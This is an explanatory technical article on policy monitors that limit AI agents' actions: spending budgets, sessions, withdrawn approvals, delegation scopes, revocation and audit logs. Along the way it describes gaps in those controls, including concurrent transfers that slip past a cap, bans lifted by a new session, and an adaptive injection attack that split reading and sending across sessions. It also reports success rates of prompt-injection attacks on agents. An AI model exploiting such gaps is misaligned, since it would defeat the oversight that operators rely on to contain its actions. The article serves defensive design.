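### Three transfers at once

Suppose an agent may transfer at most $5,000, and it requests three transfers of $2,000 at almost the same moment. AWS used this example when it released Dogwood, as InfoQ reports. The outcome depends on whether the policy adds up completed transfers (`response` events) or requested ones (`request` events):

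| Decision | Total of completed transfers | Total of requests, including this one |
|---|---|---|
| First transfer | $0, so allow | $2,000, so allow |
| Second transfer | $0, so allow | $4,000, so allow |
| Third transfer | $0, so allow | $6,000, so deny |

The monitor decides on all three transfers before any of them has finished, so a policy that adds up completed transfers allows them all, and $6,000 leaves the account. Adding the proposed amount to the total wouldn't help, because each transfer on its own is under the cap.

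Counting requests stops the third transfer, but it also includes transfers that later fail in the total. If the first transfer fails because the recipient's account is closed, only $2,000 has left the sender's account, yet the total stays at $4,000. The monitor then denies another $2,000 transfer until the failed request drops out of the time window, which can take a day.

A reservation avoids both problems. Before each transfer, the monitor checks the remaining allowance and sets the amount aside in one indivisible step. If the transfer fails, the monitor releases the amount. Wei and Xiong prove that this keeps spending within a budget B, because every step preserves the condition:

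reserved + spent ≤ B

The proof holds for any number of agents sharing the budget, provided they all use the same record and a retry doesn't count as a new operation.

A monitor can also check too late. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) analyses a control that stops an agent after B attempted unauthorised actions but checks the count only at certain points. If the agent can take up to m actions between checks, the count can reach B + m − 1 before the control stops it. With B = 3 and m = 10, that is 12. Checking after every tool call makes m equal to 1, so the count cannot exceed 3.

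### Where one history ends and another begins

In AgentCore, the application that calls the gateway chooses the session identifier, and a new identifier starts an empty history. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that the application must send the identifier with its first request. If the request passes through an agent running on AgentCore, a signed token carries the identifier, so the agent can't change it. If the application sends no identifier and the engine has a temporal policy, the request fails.

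The company therefore has to decide what one session should cover:

| One session per | What a limit covers | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A single call | Counts never build up, and the monitor never finds a required earlier step |
| Task | One piece of work, such as an order | The application has to track which calls belong to which task |
| Conversation | Everything in one conversation | Each new conversation brings a new allowance |
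| User | All of a user's conversations | Unrelated tasks share limits and restrictions |

AWS recommends one session per conversation for most interactive agents, and one per user for a rule such as "no more than 10 transfers per day". Sessions expire after 24 hours without activity, and an application can't close one early.

A new session affects the company's rules in the same way as an expired time window. The agent has to ask for the finance officer's approval again, and the ban on outside email ends, even though the agent may still have the figures in its long-term memory or in a saved file.

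One session per user would keep the ban in place, but an employee's agent that worked on the accounts in the morning couldn't book a hotel that afternoon. Per-user sessions also wouldn't protect a shared bank account, because each employee's agent would have its own limit.

A limit on an account requires a record kept for that account, regardless of who is using it. Brooker (2026), one of Dogwood's creators, gives the example of allowing only one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. With that rule, the shop can calculate the most it could refund without knowing how the agent will behave. But to enforce the rule, the record of refunds must persist between sessions.

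Wei and Xiong make the same point about tasks. If someone splits a job into ten tasks with a budget of $5,000 each, the agents can spend $50,000 unless a larger budget covers all the tasks. That larger budget requires a central record that every task depends on, so all the agents have to stop if the record is unavailable. One faulty agent can also use up the budget that the others share.

### When the rules change during a task

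AWS ends open sessions when a temporal policy changes because a session's history makes sense only under the policies in force when the session started. For example, a new rule might require an approval to state that the officer is independent, but the approvals already in the history don't include that detail. Keeping the old rules for open sessions would avoid this mismatch, but a faulty rule would then stay in force in those sessions after the company had fixed it.

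Ending the session also lifts the ban on outside email, even if the updated policy is unrelated to the ban and the figures are still in the model's context. The application should therefore start a new conversation whenever it starts a new session.

### Withdrawn approvals and unfinished operations

Suppose Dev approves the announcement at 18:00, notices a mistake at 20:00 and withdraws the approval. The withdrawal is Dev's action, not the agent's, so it doesn't enter the agent's history. The company needs another way to get this information to the monitor, such as an attribute that gives the approval's current status.

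Even then, the withdrawal may come too late. Zhou and Zhang point out that its effect depends on how far the operation has progressed:

| State of the operation | What withdrawing permission can do | What happens to a reserved amount |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet sent | Stop it | The monitor releases it |
| Sent to the service | Stop it only if the service can cancel | It stays reserved |
| No reply, outcome unknown | Block a retry, but not undo the original | It stays reserved until the service reports the outcome |
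| Completed | Nothing, though a refund may be possible | It is spent |

Scheduled actions are easy to overlook. If the company lets its agent schedule the publication, the agent might have a valid approval at 06:00 and schedule the announcement for 07:00. Dev withdraws the approval at 06:30. At 07:00, the website publishes the announcement by itself, and the monitor has no call to check. To prevent this, either the website has to check with the monitor again at 07:00, or the withdrawal has to cancel the scheduled job.

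A timeout creates a different problem, because an agent that pays an invoice and receives no reply could pay the supplier twice if it tries again. The usual solution in distributed systems is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across attempts so that the service can recognise a repeat. But Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may not repeat the same request. It might split the payment in two or use another tool, and the service would then treat the new attempt as a separate payment. The software around the model therefore has to connect each attempt to the original invoice.

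Until the service reports what happened, Wei and Xiong count the reserved amount as spent. This prevents overspending, but a service that never reports can tie up part of the budget indefinitely.

### Histories and budgets across several agents

Delegation can also divide a history, as it did with the bank's advisory and trading agents. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes keeping one history for the whole chain of agents in a session, outside the models. Each agent has a scope S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the resources it may use, A the types of action, D the classes of data and X the prohibited combinations of actions. When one agent delegates to another, the software combines the parent's scope with the scope of the child's role:

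S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The child gets only the permissions that both scopes contain, and all the prohibitions from either. The parent's earlier use also counts against the child's budget. If the session allows two irreversible actions and the parent has taken one, the child can take only one more.

Muruaga proves that, under this design, the set of resources an agent can still affect never grows from one agent in the chain to the next. The set may stay the same, however, so delegation doesn't necessarily reduce the possible damage. The result also covers only a single chain. If an agent delegates to two others, the result applies to each of them separately but not to what they do together. Limiting their combined actions requires a shared reservation like Wei and Xiong's.

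The other result is that agents can't produce a prohibited outcome by combining permitted actions. Suppose a leak requires both reading the accounts and emailing an outsider, and X contains that pair. Whichever action the agent attempts second, the monitor denies it because the first is already in the history. The proof assumes that X covers every prohibited outcome, that the monitor decides on one action at a time, and that X doesn't change during the session.

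Such a pair would be a crude version of rule 5. It would apply in either order, so an agent that emailed a hotel in the morning couldn't read the accounts in the afternoon. The ban on outside email would also last until a new session began, even if the results were already public.

To test the system, Muruaga submitted the attacker's tool calls directly, so the results don't depend on whether a model would have fallen for the attack. InjecAgent, like AgentDojo, is a benchmark of attacks on agents:

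| Attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data (InjecAgent) | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm (InjecAgent) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Sending data or money out (AgentDojo) | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Stealing data usually takes two steps, one to read it and one to send it, so a rule about combinations works well against it. Most of the direct-harm attacks that remained needed only one permitted action with a harmful argument. The rule also depends on X being complete. When Muruaga removed a single pair from X, 39.9% of the data thefts succeeded.

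The protection lowered agents' task completion rate on AgentDojo by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the risky actions, and by 13.9 points when the system denied them. Muruaga also designed the adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the system works. Only one succeeded. It did the reading in one session and the sending in another, which the system doesn't try to prevent.

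### Which agents lose authority?

If several agents share a helper, it isn't obvious what should happen when one withdraws its delegation. Suppose the results agent and the investor-relations agent both authorise a translation agent, which authorises a formatting agent. If the results agent withdraws, the translation agent still has authority from the investor-relations agent, so both helpers should be able to keep working.

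Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent the delegations as a graph G, with an arrow from each agent to those it authorises. An agent has authority if at least one path leads to it from a trusted starting point. If reach(G) is the set of agents with such a path, withdrawing delegation e should remove authority from exactly these agents:

T(e, G) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G without e)

Simpler methods can stop too many agents or too few. A method that cuts off the child and everything below it would stop both helpers in the example. A method that works only within one company could miss an agent at another company whose only authority came through the withdrawn delegation.

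The software must calculate the combined effect of withdrawing several delegations at once. If it considers the withdrawals by the results agent and investor relations separately, each with the other delegation still in place, neither removes anyone's authority, but together they remove both helpers' authority. Combining the separate answers missed at least one agent who lost authority in about 21% of 39,991 tests on random graphs.

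Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Agents with more than one parent appeared in 13 of the 25 combinations. Across 1,960 withdrawals, cutting off everything below the child gave the right answer in 35.7% of cases, and staying within one company did so in 49.0%. VERA's rule was right every time because the right answer was defined by that rule. The other methods' errors are more informative, although the workflows were test cases, not samples of real use.

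The definition doesn't fit every organisation. It assumes that any one parent's permission is enough, so it would be wrong for an agent that needs approval from two departments. It would also be wrong if the results agent withdrew its permission because someone had taken over the translation agent, since the company would then want to remove all of the translation agent's authority.

VERA also works only with the withdrawals that a monitor has received, and leaves their delivery to another system. An agent can make about v(T + δ) calls on outdated authority, where v is its rate of calls, T is how long the monitor trusts a stored permission, and δ is the delivery delay. If an agent makes a call every five seconds, the monitor trusts a stored permission for 60 seconds, and delivery takes five seconds, the agent could make about 13 such calls.

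### Actions inside a tool

A history of tool calls records little about what an agent did with a tool that can do almost anything. If the agent calls a "run this code" tool at 10:20, the history contains a request and a script. The script may have changed the announcement, but the history shows no `Edit` event, so the approval remains valid under rule 2. The company could treat every script as an edit, but then even a script that only added up a column would cancel the approval.

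It is better to check what the script does as it runs. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes an open-source runtime for scripts in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to the computer. A script can reach files or services only through operations that the runtime provides, and the runtime checks each operation against a Cedar policy. Reading a log and restarting a service are therefore checked separately. Cedar still keeps no record of earlier operations, so a rule about their order would need a history of them.

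Ordinary tools can also do more than their names suggest. The AWS Open Source Blog describes an agent that answers a question about a group of patients. The gateway logs the agent's call to a tool, but the tool then queries a clinical database, so permission to call the tool doesn't determine which patients' records the tool may read.

A tool can also change over time. Zhou and Zhang warn that it might start sending data to another company while its name and arguments stay the same. They suggest "effect contracts", descriptions of everything a tool may read, send or change. Wei and Xiong would tie each contract to one version of the tool and block calls to any version without a contract. The descriptions still have to be accurate, which is hard to establish for an outside service whose code the company using it can't inspect.

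Monitoring at a lower level reveals more actions but makes them harder to interpret. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, a system that intercepts a browser agent's web requests. It can detect requests that a record of tool calls would omit, but someone has to specify which requests amount to a purchase.

### Keeping the record accurate and private

Dogwood's developers leave several requirements to whoever runs the monitor. According to InfoQ, timestamps must be trustworthy, events must be authenticated, and the names of actions and fields must stay consistent. If an update renames `Edit` to `EditDocument`, for example, a policy that still checks for `Edit` will miss the renamed events, so an old approval will remain valid.

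An accurate clock matters most for checking expiry and order. If a tool's clock is ten minutes slow, an edit made after an approval could appear to come before it. The monitor should therefore record its own time for each event and not rely on times that the agent or its tools supply.

Muruaga's system protects the stored record with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before. Changing or deleting an entry in the middle breaks the chain, but deleting the latest entries doesn't, because no remaining entry contains their hashes. One of those entries might be the edit that cancelled the approval just before publication. To detect the loss, the company has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else. VERA uses a similar safeguard for withdrawals, rejecting any log shorter than one it has already received.

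If the log is unavailable, Muruaga's system denies every action. This prevents gaps in the record, but a storage failure at 06:55 on results day would delay the announcement.

A service with several customers has to keep their histories separate. AgentCore does this by combining the session identifier with the caller's authenticated identity, so two callers who use the same session identifier still get separate histories. On a gateway without authentication, those two callers share a history, so one caller's actions can use up the other's limit or satisfy a condition the other was supposed to meet. AWS describes temporal policies on such gateways as "advisory only".

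The history is also sensitive. If it includes the result of the agent's call to read the accounts, it contains the unreleased figures, so rule 5 should apply to the history as well as to the agent's emails. Otherwise, an engineer investigating a slow policy could learn the company's profit before the public does.

The company can reduce this risk by storing less. Rules 1 to 3 need the version number, the people involved and the times, but not the text of the announcement. A hash can show which text an officer approved without revealing it. But an auditor may later want to know what the agent wrote, and a new rule may depend on a detail that the company didn't keep. The company could store the full results separately, with tighter access and a fixed deletion date, and give the monitor only the fields its policies use.
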